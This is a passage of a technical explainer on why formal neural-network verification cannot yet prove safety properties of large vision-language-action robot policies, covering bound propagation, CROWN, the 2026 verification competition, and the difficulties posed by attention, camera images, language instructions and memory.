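# Why large learned robot policies resist formal guarantees

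## What are large robot policies, and what would it mean to guarantee that one is safe?

A large robot policy is a neural network, with hundreds of millions of parameters or more, that maps sensor readings and an instruction to robot actions. In robotics, a policy is any rule that picks the next action, and parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Most of these policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Engineers build a VLA by taking a network that has learned from web data how pictures and text go together, then training it on recordings of robots at work until it produces movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the term VLA to RT-2, a 2023 Google model. Robots that run VLAs now fold laundry, make espresso and tidy kitchens that were not in their training data.

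A robot arm can also break things and hurt people, so it matters what anyone can promise about the network controlling it. The strongest promise would be a formal guarantee, which is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. No current tool can produce one for a whole VLA.

### From an instruction to a movement

Suppose a person tells a two-armed kitchen robot to put the cup in the sink. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a current model from the company Physical Intelligence in enough detail to trace how it processes that instruction.

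Up to four cameras supply pictures: one at the front, one on each wrist and sometimes one at the rear. Software scales each picture to 448 by 448 pixels, or about 600,000 numbers at three colour values per pixel. It also adds up to six earlier frames from each camera, spaced one second apart. An image encoder with 400 million parameters condenses all this into tokens, which are lists of numbers in the format that a language model uses for words.

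The tokens enter the language backbone together with the robot's joint positions and the text of the instruction. The backbone started as Google's Gemma 3 and has 4 billion parameters, including the image encoder. The text usually also contains a smaller step, such as "pick up the cup", which comes from a person or from another network with the same architecture. Sometimes a separate image generator, developed from a 14-billion-parameter model, adds pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. The backbone passes its activations, the intermediate numbers in its layers, to the next stage instead of writing a reply.

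The next stage is the action head, here a network of 860 million parameters. Using a technique called flow matching, it refines random noise in five steps into an action chunk, a sequence of 50 actions. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before switching to a new chunk. On an arm that takes 50 commands a second, that is 0.3 or 0.5 seconds of movement. Each action lists target positions for the joints or the hand. A PD controller, a standard feedback rule that pushes each joint toward its target and damps the motion, turns these targets into motor commands.

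Kadam and Parsa write the policy as π(Aₜ | oₜ), a probability distribution over action chunks Aₜ given an observation oₜ, which consists of images, an instruction and joint readings. In a policy like π0.7, the randomness comes from the noise at the start of the action head, so the same images and instruction can produce different movements on different runs. Any proof has to cover this noise too.

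Other VLAs differ mainly in the last stage. RT-2 and OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, divide the range of each action dimension into bins, and the language model picks a bin as it would pick a word. *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026) describes an OpenVLA action as a list of seven numbers. OpenVLA computes them using two image encoders, a small connecting network and a language model.

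### How large they are

Robot policies differ in parameter count by a factor of more than a thousand. SmolVLA, a model for consumer hardware, has 0.45 billion parameters, π0.7 has about 5 billion, OpenVLA has 7 billion and RT-2 has 55 billion. Kadam and Parsa put most recent models between 3 and 7 billion, and RT-2 is the largest robot policy in their survey, which runs to October 2026. On 17 November 2026, *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presented a policy with about ten times as many parameters as RT-2. It joins a new action head to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a vision-language model with 552 billion parameters.

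That figure overstates the computation behind one action chunk. Yu and colleagues run only the first 20 of the language network's 40 layers, and the model is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through a small share of the parameters. A chunk takes 216 milliseconds on four data-centre GPUs. A proof about ScaleVLA could leave out the layers that never run, but it couldn't leave out an expert just because one input doesn't activate it. The proof has to cover a whole set of inputs, and others in the set may activate that expert.

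### The older way to build a robot

A classical robot stack uses a separate module for each job. One module estimates where the cup is, a planner computes a path for the arm that clears the tap, and a controller follows the path. Each module outputs a quantity with a known meaning, so an engineer can write a requirement for it (say, that the estimated position lies within a centimetre of the true one) and test or prove it in isolation. In ScaleVLA, the corresponding intermediate result is a sequence of tokens, each consisting of 5,120 numbers, and no engineer assigned a meaning to any of those numbers.

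The difference matters when something goes wrong. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) imagine a robot that has to find a cup, wash it and put it down, but its gripper closes without securing the cup. The position estimate may be out of date, the grasp may be unsuitable, or the movement may have come too late. Identifying the cause requires evidence from the components involved. An end-to-end policy has no such components to inspect, because a single trained network turns raw sensor input into actions. In *Weights or Skills?*, Jena (2026) goes further and argues that what an end-to-end VLA has learned "cannot be edited, audited, or recombined after training".

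That is a little too strong. Further training does alter a policy, and in some hierarchical VLAs one network produces something a person can read, such as a short command or a path drawn on the camera image, and a separate network carries it out. The two designs also mix in practice. Even π0.7 ends in a controller that any control engineer could analyse, but the part that determines where the arm should go is a network of 5 billion parameters that contains no specification.

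### What a proof would have to show

A formal guarantee has the form "for every input satisfying P, the output satisfies Q." P defines a set of inputs and Q defines the acceptable outputs, and together they form the specification.

For example, suppose a network with a single unit reads the distance d to the nearest obstacle, in metres, and outputs a forward speed v = max(0, d − 0.5), in metres per second. Let P be "d lies between 0 and 0.5" and Q be "v is at most 0.1". Testing every distance is impossible because there are infinitely many, so a verifier, a program that checks such properties, searches for a counterexample, which is a distance that satisfies P but gives a speed that violates Q. For v to exceed 0.1, d would have to exceed 0.6, but P allows nothing above 0.5, so no counterexample exists and the property is proved. If P allowed distances up to one metre, the verifier would find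 a counterexample such as d = 0.7, which gives v = 0.2.

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, write the same search as a formula, ∃x: P(x) ∧ Q(N(x)), where N is the network. Their Q stands for the forbidden outputs, the reverse of the usage here. If a verifier reports that no x satisfies the formula, the network produces no forbidden output for any input that satisfies P. A verifier can also run out of time or memory before it reaches an answer.

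A safety proof is only as good as its choice of P, which sets the inputs it covers, and Q, the property it proves about the outputs. The proof above does not cover a dirty sensor that reports 0.9 metres when a child is 0.3 metres away. If a robot moving at 0.1 metres per second can still crush a finger, Q was the wrong property to prove. For the robot at the sink, N takes in millions of pixel values, a sentence, the joint readings and the noise. P would have to specify which combinations of these inputs represent a kitchen with a cup in it, and Q would have to specify which action chunks are safe there.

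### One action and the whole run

The toy property concerns a single output, but people who share a kitchen with a robot care about what happens over minutes. During that time, each action the policy takes changes the scene, which changes the next picture the policy receives. Engineers call this cycle the closed loop.

Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, define failure for both single actions and whole runs. Their model contains a physical state s, an observation map that gives what the sensors record in s, and a transition map that gives the next state after an action a. An action is invalid in state s if it would break a physical or environmental constraint, for instance by driving the arm into a solid obstacle. A run fails if any action in it is invalid or if the final state misses the goal. This definition of a failed run covers more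 than safety, since a robot that leaves the cup on the counter has failed even if it caused no harm. The safety part requires every action in the run to be valid.

A run can be unsafe even if each action in it looks acceptable on its own. An engineer might prove that a policy never commands more than two centimetres of movement per step, but the arm could still push a glass off the counter in thirty steps. Whether an action is safe depends on where the glass is, which can't be determined from the network's outputs alone.

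A proof about the closed loop therefore needs a transition map, a mathematical description of how the arm, the cup, the water and anyone who walks in can move. The map must also include delay. ScaleVLA had a median round trip of 384 milliseconds per chunk on a real robot. If someone reaches into the sink just after the cameras have taken their pictures, the movement already under way will not adjust for the hand.

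### Four kinds of claim

Claims about the safety of a robot policy differ in what they assert and in what they take for granted. Four kinds matter here.

1. A proof about the whole policy asserts that the complete network, from pixels to actions, satisfies Q for every input in P. It assumes that P covers the situations the robot will meet, that Q captures the harm people care about, and that the network in the proof matches the one on the chip, rounding errors included. If the claim is about the closed loop, it also assumes a correct model of the surroundings.
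2. A proof about one component asserts the same kind of thing about a part of the system, such as a small network or a filter that has the last word on every action. Such a proof can hold whatever the large network puts out. It assumes that the danger shows up in the component's own inputs (a distance sensor, for example), that those inputs are accurate, and that no command reaches the motors by another route.
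3. A statistical bound asserts, with a stated confidence, that the failure rate lies below some figure. It assumes that the trials were independent draws from the conditions of use. It allows for failures and does not identify the inputs that cause them.
4. A record of tests asserts that certain things happened on certain runs. It assumes honest counting and a clear criterion, and on its own it supports no figure for runs that nobody has tried.

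The ScaleVLA trials show how much a test record can differ from a bound. Yu and colleagues had the robot plug a phone charger into a power strip. It succeeded in 9 of 10 trials from familiar starting positions and in 8 of 15 after they had moved the charger or the strip. These numbers measure skill rather than safety, because a trial counted as a success if the plug was in and the gripper had let go, even if the robot scratched the table, and as a failure otherwise, even if it did no harm.

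Another remark in the same paper bears more directly on safety. A rival policy with a 2-billion-parameter backbone triggered several safety stops because the arms came too close to something, while ScaleVLA triggered none in its 25 trials. Turning that result into a bound requires assuming that the 25 trials resemble future use. Even then, the strongest conclusion at 95 percent confidence is that such stops occur in fewer than about 11 percent of runs. Lowering that bound to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 consecutive trials without a stop. At just under two minutes each, the typical time of a successful ScaleVLA trial, a single robot would need more than a year of continuous work.

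Company announcements can use even looser measures of success. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) introduces NVIDIA's GR00T 2, a world action model, which is closely related to a VLA but also predicts how the scene will change. GR00T 2 completed 40 of 50 tasks "at least once" without demonstrations of those tasks. This is a striking result about capability, but it doesn't show how many attempts failed.

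### The thesis

Corsi and colleagues write that end-to-end policies such as π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, come with no formal guarantees, and that their scale and architectural complexity put them far beyond existing verification tools, "leaving safety entirely to empirical evaluation". If this is right, nobody can offer a proof about the whole policy, and the case for its safety has to rest on test records and statistical bounds.

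They also doubt that testing can provide such a guarantee. For systems that need "five nines", or 99.999 percent reliability, they call the necessary amount of testing infeasible, and add that failures may appear outside the test conditions. The second objection is stronger. A hundred robots could run 300,000 two-minute trials in about four days, plus the time to reset the scene, but no number of trials in one kitchen can establish how the robots will behave in another.

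The sentence also motivates their own remedy, a small network that makes the final choice of action and that existing tools can verify. "Entirely" therefore applies to end-to-end policies as they stand, since the remedy does yield a proof, though only about one component. The following sections examine the sentence part by part, starting with how far existing tools reach and whether scale or architecture stops them. Later sections cover whether anyone can write down the property to prove, and how much testing is still needed after component proofs and statistical bounds.

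## How does neural network verification work, and how large a network can it check?

Readers need to know what a verifier does with a network to judge whether scale or architecture is the bigger reason existing tools cannot verify end-to-end policies.

Most verifiers push a whole set of inputs through the network, layer by layer, and calculate a range that is certain to contain every output. Researchers call this bound propagation. If everything in the range is acceptable, the property holds for the whole set. The hard part is keeping the range narrow. A range that is too wide includes outputs the network never produces, and if some of those are forbidden, the verifier can't prove the property even though it is true.

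### Intervals

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, gives every number in the network a lower and an upper limit. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. To find the smallest possible sum, the verifier takes the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative one. For a layer y = Wx + b, with W⁺ for the positive weights and W⁻ for the negative ones, the limits are

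lower(y) = W⁺ lower(x) + W⁻ upper(x) + b
upper(y) = W⁺ upper(x) + W⁻ lower(x) + b

An activation function sits between linear layers. The most common one in verification work is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The verifier can easily compute the limits of the ReLU's output by applying the function to both ends of the input interval.

Interval arithmetic takes little compute, but it ignores how values depend on each other. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. The first layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the second computes z = y₁ + y₂. Interval arithmetic gives a range of [−2, 2] for both y₁ and y₂, and therefore [−4, 4] for z. But z could reach 4 only if x₂ were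 1 in the first layer's sum and −1 in its difference, which is impossible. Because x₂ cancels out, z equals 2x₁ and its true range is [−2, 2].

In a deep network, the limits get looser with each layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this effect by using intervals for some of the intermediate limits in networks that read handwritten digits, with 256 units per layer. The final limits barely changed in a two-layer network, but they shifted by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer network. They still contained every true output, but limits that loose are rarely useful.

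### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method from 2018, avoids much of this loss by bounding each output between two linear functions of the original inputs, one that never exceeds the output and one that never falls below it. It finds these functions by working backward from the output, replacing each quantity with the expression that produced it. In the example, it replaces y₁ and y₂ with their formulas, x₂ cancels, and the result is the exact range [−2, 2].

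A ReLU complicates the substitution because it isn't linear. If its input x is always positive or always negative, the ReLU acts as a straight line and nothing is lost. The trouble comes when the range of x runs from a negative number l to a positive number u. CROWN then encloses the ReLU between two lines:

λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l) / (u − l), where λ is any number from 0 to 1.

The speed controller from the previous section, for example, sets the speed to v = max(0, d − 0.5), where d is the distance to an obstacle. If d ranges from 0 to 1 metre, the ReLU's input, d − 0.5, ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and the upper line simplifies to v ≤ d/2. This proves that the robot, at its current speed, always needs at least two seconds to reach the obstacle. Intervals can't prove this, because they only establish that v and d/2 both lie between 0 and 0.5, which leaves open a speed of 0.5 at a distance of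 zero. The line also allows some speeds that the controller never produces, such as 0.25 at half a metre, where the true speed is zero.

The verifier can choose any slope λ from 0 to 1 for the lower line. Suppose the engineer also wants to show that the robot never moves too slowly, with v never below d/2 − 0.3. In fact, v always stays at least 0.05 above that limit. With λ = 0 or λ = 1, the computed bound still allows v to fall 0.2 below the limit, but λ = ½ proves the requirement. An extension called α-CROWN searches for good slopes across all such units, using the same kind of gradient method that trains networks.

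All these methods are sound, which means they never report a false property as proved. They aren't complete, because in a deep network even the best slopes may give bounds too loose to decide whether the property holds, and the verifier then returns "unknown".

### Splitting the problem

Given enough time, a complete verifier always determines whether the property holds. It usually does this with branch and bound. When the bounds are too loose to give an answer, the verifier splits the problem into parts and computes bounds for each part separately.

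For the dawdling property, the natural cut is at half a metre. The speed is exactly 0 below that distance and d − 0.5 above it. The ReLU is a straight line in each half, so the verifier needs no approximation, and the property holds in both halves with a margin of 0.05. In a larger network, the verifier keeps cutting until it has proved every part, found a real counterexample or run out of time.

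With n units whose inputs can take either sign, there may be up to 2ⁿ parts, so thirty such units can produce about a billion. Good bounds let the verifier rule out most combinations early and in large groups. A further extension, β-CROWN, builds the cuts into the bound computation so that a GPU can process thousands of parts at once.

### Why no method is fast on every network

The exponential growth comes partly from the problem itself, not only from current software. The 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof uses 3-SAT, a classic problem in logic. Given a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them.

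A ReLU network can represent such a puzzle, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause "a or b or not c" fails, and 0 otherwise. Adding up these units over all clauses gives the number of failed clauses. To detect inputs between 0 and 1, the network also computes x − max(0, 2x − 1) for each input x, which is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes all these outputs zero. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and with it every other problem in the class NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

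The NP-completeness theorem describes the worst case, so a particular trained network may still have a fast proof. The theorem also doesn't apply to incomplete methods such as CROWN, which run in polynomial time because they may return "unknown". It isn't specific to large networks either. The puzzle network needs only one hidden layer, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of such networks with 35,000 parameters or fewer. NP-completeness is therefore a poor explanation for why nobody has verified a VLA, since it applies equally to small networks that verifiers handle well.

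### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP, an annual contest, is the best public record of what verifiers can do. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools, and the organisers ran them on rented machines of equal cost. Each task, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and loses none for running out of time.

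The main track had 3,373 instances. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the methods described above and solved 3,164 of them, or 94 percent. It proved the property in 1,982 instances, or 59 percent of the total, and found counterexamples in the other 1,182 it solved. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Two developers built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

The networks vary enormously. This selection comes from the benchmark descriptions that Ladner and colleagues collected:

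| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Set of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for simple control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Every state within fixed limits |
| Sentence classifier (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | A box around paraphrases of one sentence |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of aircraft states |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Every pixel value shifts by up to 1/255 |
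| Indoor object recognition (MetaRoom) | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | Tiny camera movements |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | Small ranges of one distance and four noise values |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | From a single pixel to all pixels |

Nearly a third of the instances behind the 94 percent, 1,080 of them, come from the sentence classifier, which has 4,000 parameters and a time limit of 20 seconds per instance. The benchmarks are also meant to be within reach of the tools. A benchmark enters the main track only if at least half of the participants vote for it, and its time limits normally have to add up to six hours or less. The people who propose benchmarks also simplify the networks. The vision transformers in the table were deliberately made "relatively shallow and narrow", with just two or three layers, and one standard component was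 replaced with a simpler one. For an object detector, the proposers replaced the main part of the original network with a much smaller one.

They also removed easy cases, such as images that a basic version of CROWN could already verify. The score therefore measures progress on problems chosen to be neither trivial nor impossibly hard, so it doesn't tell us what share of real networks verifiers can handle.

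Verification tools can give wrong answers. The organisers counted one incorrect or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT and none from Vibecheck. A program can have bugs even when the method it implements is sound, and most of the methods assume exact arithmetic, whereas real networks round their numbers. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

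### The price of a network that is easy to verify

Developers can also make a network easier to verify by penalising loose bounds during training. One of the 2026 benchmarks shows the drawback of this method. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. Standard accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which the verifier also proves that no permitted change to the pixels alters the answer.

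The best certified accuracy was 66 percent, for a network with a standard accuracy of 84 percent. The network sorted small photographs into ten classes, and each pixel could shift by up to 2/255, or two steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. When the permitted shift was 8/255, the guarantee had to cover a larger set of inputs, and the corresponding network had a standard accuracy of only 57 percent and a certified accuracy of 35 percent.

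Of the 60,000 attempts, 2,994 (5 percent) ran out of time. The effect of widening the network depended on the size of the shift. At 2/255, timeouts more than doubled, from 658 to 1,433, but at 8/255 they stayed almost level, at 134 and 132.

### What limits a verifier, if not size

The competition's largest network has 138 million parameters, while the two in its vision transformer benchmark have fewer than 80,000 each. The designers of those two would have had no reason to make them so small if parameter count set the limit on what can be verified.

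Verifying VGG-16 is feasible partly because some of the properties checked allow very little of the input to change. If only one pixel in 50,176 changes, most units in the network receive nearly the same input. The verifier can treat a ReLU as linear if its input can't change sign, so that unit adds no approximation error and doesn't need to be split into cases. The number of units that can switch largely determines how much computation verification takes, and it depends on both the input set and the network. The image generators have up to 68 million parameters, and some use a vision transformer, but they benefit in a similar way because only five of their inputs vary.

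Transformers, the architecture behind the language backbone of a VLA, are harder to verify for a different reason. In a step called attention, a transformer compares tokens by multiplying numbers that both depend on the input, then converts the resulting scores into weights with softmax, a function that uses exponentials and a division. Cutting a ReLU's input range at zero makes it exactly linear on each side, but no finite number of cuts makes a product or an exponential exactly linear, so some slack always remains.

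The size of the input set matters just as much. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bounded the error of a small network attached to the sixth layer of GPT-2, an early language model. For the same network, the median bound was 11 when each input could vary by 0.01, 320 at 0.1, and 51,200 at 0.5. Rewording a sentence typically changed the values at that layer by about 0.7, so the tightest bounds covered far less variation than matters in practice.

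MetaRoom, the benchmark closest to household robotics, has the same limitation. It uses a network that recognises indoor objects from camera images, and its properties cover camera movements such as 0.01 millimetres forward or a turn of 0.00025 degrees, which are smaller than the movements a robot's camera makes whenever the arm vibrates.

### How the limit is moving

The tools are getting better. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams took part that year and the main track had 16 benchmarks. A year later, the main track had 24. Half the participants have to vote for a benchmark to include it, so the increase suggests that more tools can handle more kinds of networks.

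One line of work reduces the memory each GPU needs. Verifiers usually keep the whole network and all their intermediate results on a single GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split this data across two, using a technique called sharding that developers already use to train large models. Their biggest test network had over a billion weights in a single hidden layer, and sharding cut peak memory from about 27 gigabytes to 13.5 per GPU. That test measured memory use and did not prove a safety property, but they did prove a robustness property from the 2024 competition on an image classifier with about 95 megabytes of weights.

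More importantly, they found that the slopes α,β-CROWN stores often take up far more memory than the weights. During branch and bound, it has to store the slopes of its lower lines for every unit and for every part of the problem that it processes at the same time. For a digit classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes, so sharding the weights saved nothing. Until someone shards the slopes as well, adding GPUs won't help much with complete proofs about large networks.

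Other work tightens the bounds for attention. Huang, Wei and colleagues, in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, designed more precise linear bounds for the products. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, keep these products in exact form where they can and use the fact that softmax weights add up to 1. Suppose the weights on three tokens lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. Taken separately, the ranges allow the first two weights to be equal, so a verifier can't prove that the first token gets the most attention. But the lower limits add up to 1, so the weights must be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token gets the most attention.

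Zhang and colleagues applied these methods to GPT-2, whose small version has 124 million parameters in 12 layers. They tried to prove that the token receiving the most attention in the first layer stays the same when every number encoding the text varies by up to 0.001, and succeeded in 70 percent of cases, compared with 44 percent for CROWN. Attacks, which search for inputs that change the answer, showed that no method could prove more than 73 percent.

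In the second layer, the share fell to 48 percent, against a ceiling of 78 percent. The result was weaker for the medium version of GPT-2, which has 355 million parameters, roughly three times as many as the small version. Its share was 41 percent, against a ceiling of 91 percent, even though the permitted variation was only half as large. Each case took about 2,700 seconds, over a hundred times the 22 seconds for the small version.

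Zhang and colleagues also tested the complete small model. In 45 of 50 cases, its most likely next token stayed ahead of the other 19 leading candidates when the numbers encoding the text varied by up to 0.002. Against the entire vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this held in 20 of 50 cases. This is the largest whole-transformer result here, but the permitted variation is only 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest different word, so the test covers no sentence other than the original. The calculation for the deeper layers also relies on an error estimate obtained by sampling and then doubled for safety. The researchers call the result sound, and their attacks found no counterexample. But an estimate from samples isn't a proven bound, so these certificates don't meet the previous section's definition of a formal guarantee.

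Ladner and Althoff worked with larger models, up to Gemma 2 2B with 2.6 billion parameters, but their proofs cover only sparse autoencoders attached to those models. A sparse autoencoder translates a layer's activations into features a person can interpret, then reconstructs the activations from those features. The proofs put an upper limit on the reconstruction error for every input in a box around the activations that several paraphrases of a sentence produce at one word, in one layer. The language model supplies these activations, but the proofs don't involve its weights.

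The result is still considerable, because the autoencoder for one layer of Llama 3.2 1B, a language model from Meta, has more than 500 million weights, nearly four times as many as VGG-16, and the researchers ran their experiments on a laptop. However, the autoencoder has only one hidden layer, and its structure allows a shortcut that a deep network's doesn't. For GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff also verified add-ons that imitate part of the model, and those proofs involve about 5 million of GPT-2's own weights per layer.

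One goal is to verify an entire language model block by block, rather than analysing the whole network at once. For each block, a verifier would prove that every input in one box leads to an output inside the next block's box, and the chain of boxes would then cover the model. So far, the proofs for successive blocks don't connect. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes would have to be about five times larger.

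Better tools can't fix every failed proof, because sometimes the claim being checked is false. GPT-2 changes its next token in 21 percent of cases when someone replaces a single word with a synonym. In those cases, the model would have to change before anyone could prove that its answer is stable.

### The distance to a robot policy

π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters, which makes it 36 times as large as VGG-16 and 40 times as large as the small GPT-2. It is about 66,000 times the size of the larger of the two networks in the vision transformer benchmark, where every pixel can vary.

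The inputs also differ greatly in size. π0.7 takes in up to 28 images, the current frame and six earlier ones from each of four cameras, which amount to about 17 million numbers. VGG-16 takes in 150,528 numbers, and the benchmark's transformers take in 3,072. Depth adds to the difficulty. The transformers have two or three layers, while ScaleVLA has 20 in its language network alone.

Suppose verifiers overcame all of this, and someone proved for π0.7 what the competition's tools try to prove for the small transformers, that the planned movement stays almost the same if no pixel value shifts by more than 1/255. That proof would cover only one moment, and the robot starts a new action chunk every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. An hour of work therefore involves 7,200 to 12,000 observations, and each would need its own proof. Moving the cup by a centimetre would change many pixels by much more than 1/255,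 so the proof would not cover the new scene.

The proofs about ACAS Xu and the small control tasks are more useful because their inputs are physical quantities. A range of distances or speeds describes situations engineers care about, and a handful of such ranges can cover all of them. This makes small safety modules realistic targets for verification. Ranges of pixel values don't describe a VLA's situations in this way. A VLA also has three features that no network in the competition combines: plain-language instructions, an action head that refines noise in several steps, and a closed loop in which small errors can grow.

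## What in the design of robot policies makes verification harder than size alone?

Even a VLA cut down to 138 million parameters would be harder to verify than VGG-16, which is the same size and is the largest network in the verification competition. The policy multiplies its inputs together, takes sentences as input, starts from random noise, runs one of its networks several times per movement, and changes the scene that supplies its next input. These features either loosen a verifier's bounds or enlarge the set of inputs that a proof has to cover.

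### Attention

Attention multiplies numbers q from one token by numbers k from another. Because both vary with the input, a verifier that uses linear bounds has to enclose the curved surface q × k between planes. If q lies between q⁻ and q⁺, and k between k⁻ and k⁺, one valid upper plane is

qk ≤ k⁺q + q⁻k − q⁻k⁺

This planar bound exceeds the true product by exactly (q − q⁻)(k⁺ − k). Suppose q and k both range from −1 to 1. When both are 0, the product is 0 but the bound is 1. When q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1 but the bound is 3. Doubling both ranges quadruples the error. Each attention score is a sum of many such products.

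A second plane, k⁻q + q⁺k − q⁺k⁻, is exact at that corner but equally loose at the opposite one. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) combine the two by taking the lower plane at each point. The resulting bound is tighter but not linear, so they express it with a ReLU and reuse the linear bounds that verifiers already have for ReLUs. This improved precision on most of their 1,400 test problems. They tested ten models that classify the sentiment of short texts, and they describe transformer verification as still "at a very early stage".

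Attention also makes verification harder at similar size. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) studied a simulated car that has to brake before it hits an obstacle. One network estimates the distance to the obstacle from a camera image. When that network used convolutions and had 98,000 parameters, 10 GPU-hours were enough to prove safety for 120 small regions of starting distances and speeds. With an attention network of 112,000 parameters, the same budget covered 55 regions, and with one of 1.73 million parameters it covered 10. Attention roughly halved the number of regions proved safe, and making the attention network 15 times larger cut that number by about another factor of five.

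### Camera images

Engineers want proofs about positions and speeds, but the policy receives pixels. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that no formula turns a physical state into a camera image. Researchers therefore train a second network to approximate the camera, and the verifier has to propagate its sets of possible states through that network as well as the policy.

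Even with a perfect camera model, a verifier that bounds each pixel separately has to cover images that could never occur. If a cup slides one centimetre along a counter, the possible images form a single curve, with one image for each position. A box around those images lets every pixel vary independently. If 1,000 pixels can each show either cup or counter, the box has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ corners. Almost none of them show a possible cup, but the bounds on the policy's output must hold for all of them. Linear bounds preserve some of the dependence between pixels, but they lose part of it at every ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative.

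Geng and colleagues measured how much longer it takes to compute tighter bounds for small controllers that take in 96-by-96-pixel images. For one region of starting states and 20 control steps, interval arithmetic took about 0.1 seconds, an intermediate method took one to two seconds, and CROWN took 53 to 98 seconds. Interval arithmetic gave results up to 53 times wider than the intermediate method. Most of the remaining looseness came from the images rather than the physics. These images have 9,216 pixels, whereas π0.7 takes in about 17 million numbers.

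### Instructions in plain language

Because brightness varies continuously, a verifier can cover infinitely many pixel values with one interval, but sentences have no such natural interval. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) note that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10³⁰ possible ten-word instructions. A verifier that can only query the model would have to try all of them in the worst case.

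A verifier with access to the weights can do better, for example by checking a box of values that contains the numbers encoding several words. But words that appear in similar sentences tend to have similar numbers, even when they call for opposite movements, as "left" and "right" do. A box wide enough to cover many instructions is likely to include some that require different behaviour.

Verification also faces theoretical limits when the input text can be of any length. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) proves that, for a broad class of transformers, no algorithm can always determine whether some input produces a given output. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) considers transformers whose numbers have fixed precision, as on a real computer. An algorithm can then always answer the question, but the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which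 means that the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A robot policy accepts only a limited amount of text, so neither result rules out a proof about it. Both results also describe worst cases, as does the NP-completeness of ReLU verification.

Restricting the language a robot accepts would help verification far more than a faster algorithm would. Agarwal and colleagues recommend input sets that a grammar or a logical rule can describe. A robot that accepts 200 fixed commands needs 200 proofs, each of which still has to cover all the images. But the robot would lose the ability to follow free-form instructions, which is a main reason for building it on a language model.

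### Memory

A policy without memory chooses its next action from the current scene alone. π0.7 can also use six earlier frames from each camera, so its action can depend on the past six seconds. A verifier then has to track sets of histories instead of sets of states. If 12 numbers describe the scene at one moment, describing the current moment and the six earlier ones takes 84.

Some networks instead compress the past into a fixed-length list of numbers and update it at every step. Verifiers usually copy the network for each step, which takes more computation the longer the robot runs. Enclosing the memory in a box and updating the box takes less computation, but the box can grow even while the memory itself settles down. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an example of this growth with a memory of two numbers. Each step rotates the pair by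 45 degrees, shrinks it by about 15 percent and adds a small input of size at most ε. The true values stay within a circle of radius 4.7ε.

However, an upright box must be larger to contain a rotated one. This enlargement outweighs the shrinking, so the box grows by about 20 percent per step and extends about 23,000ε in each direction after 50 steps. Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect. The verifier can avoid it here by using disks instead of boxes, because rotating a disk doesn't change its shape.

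### Random sampling

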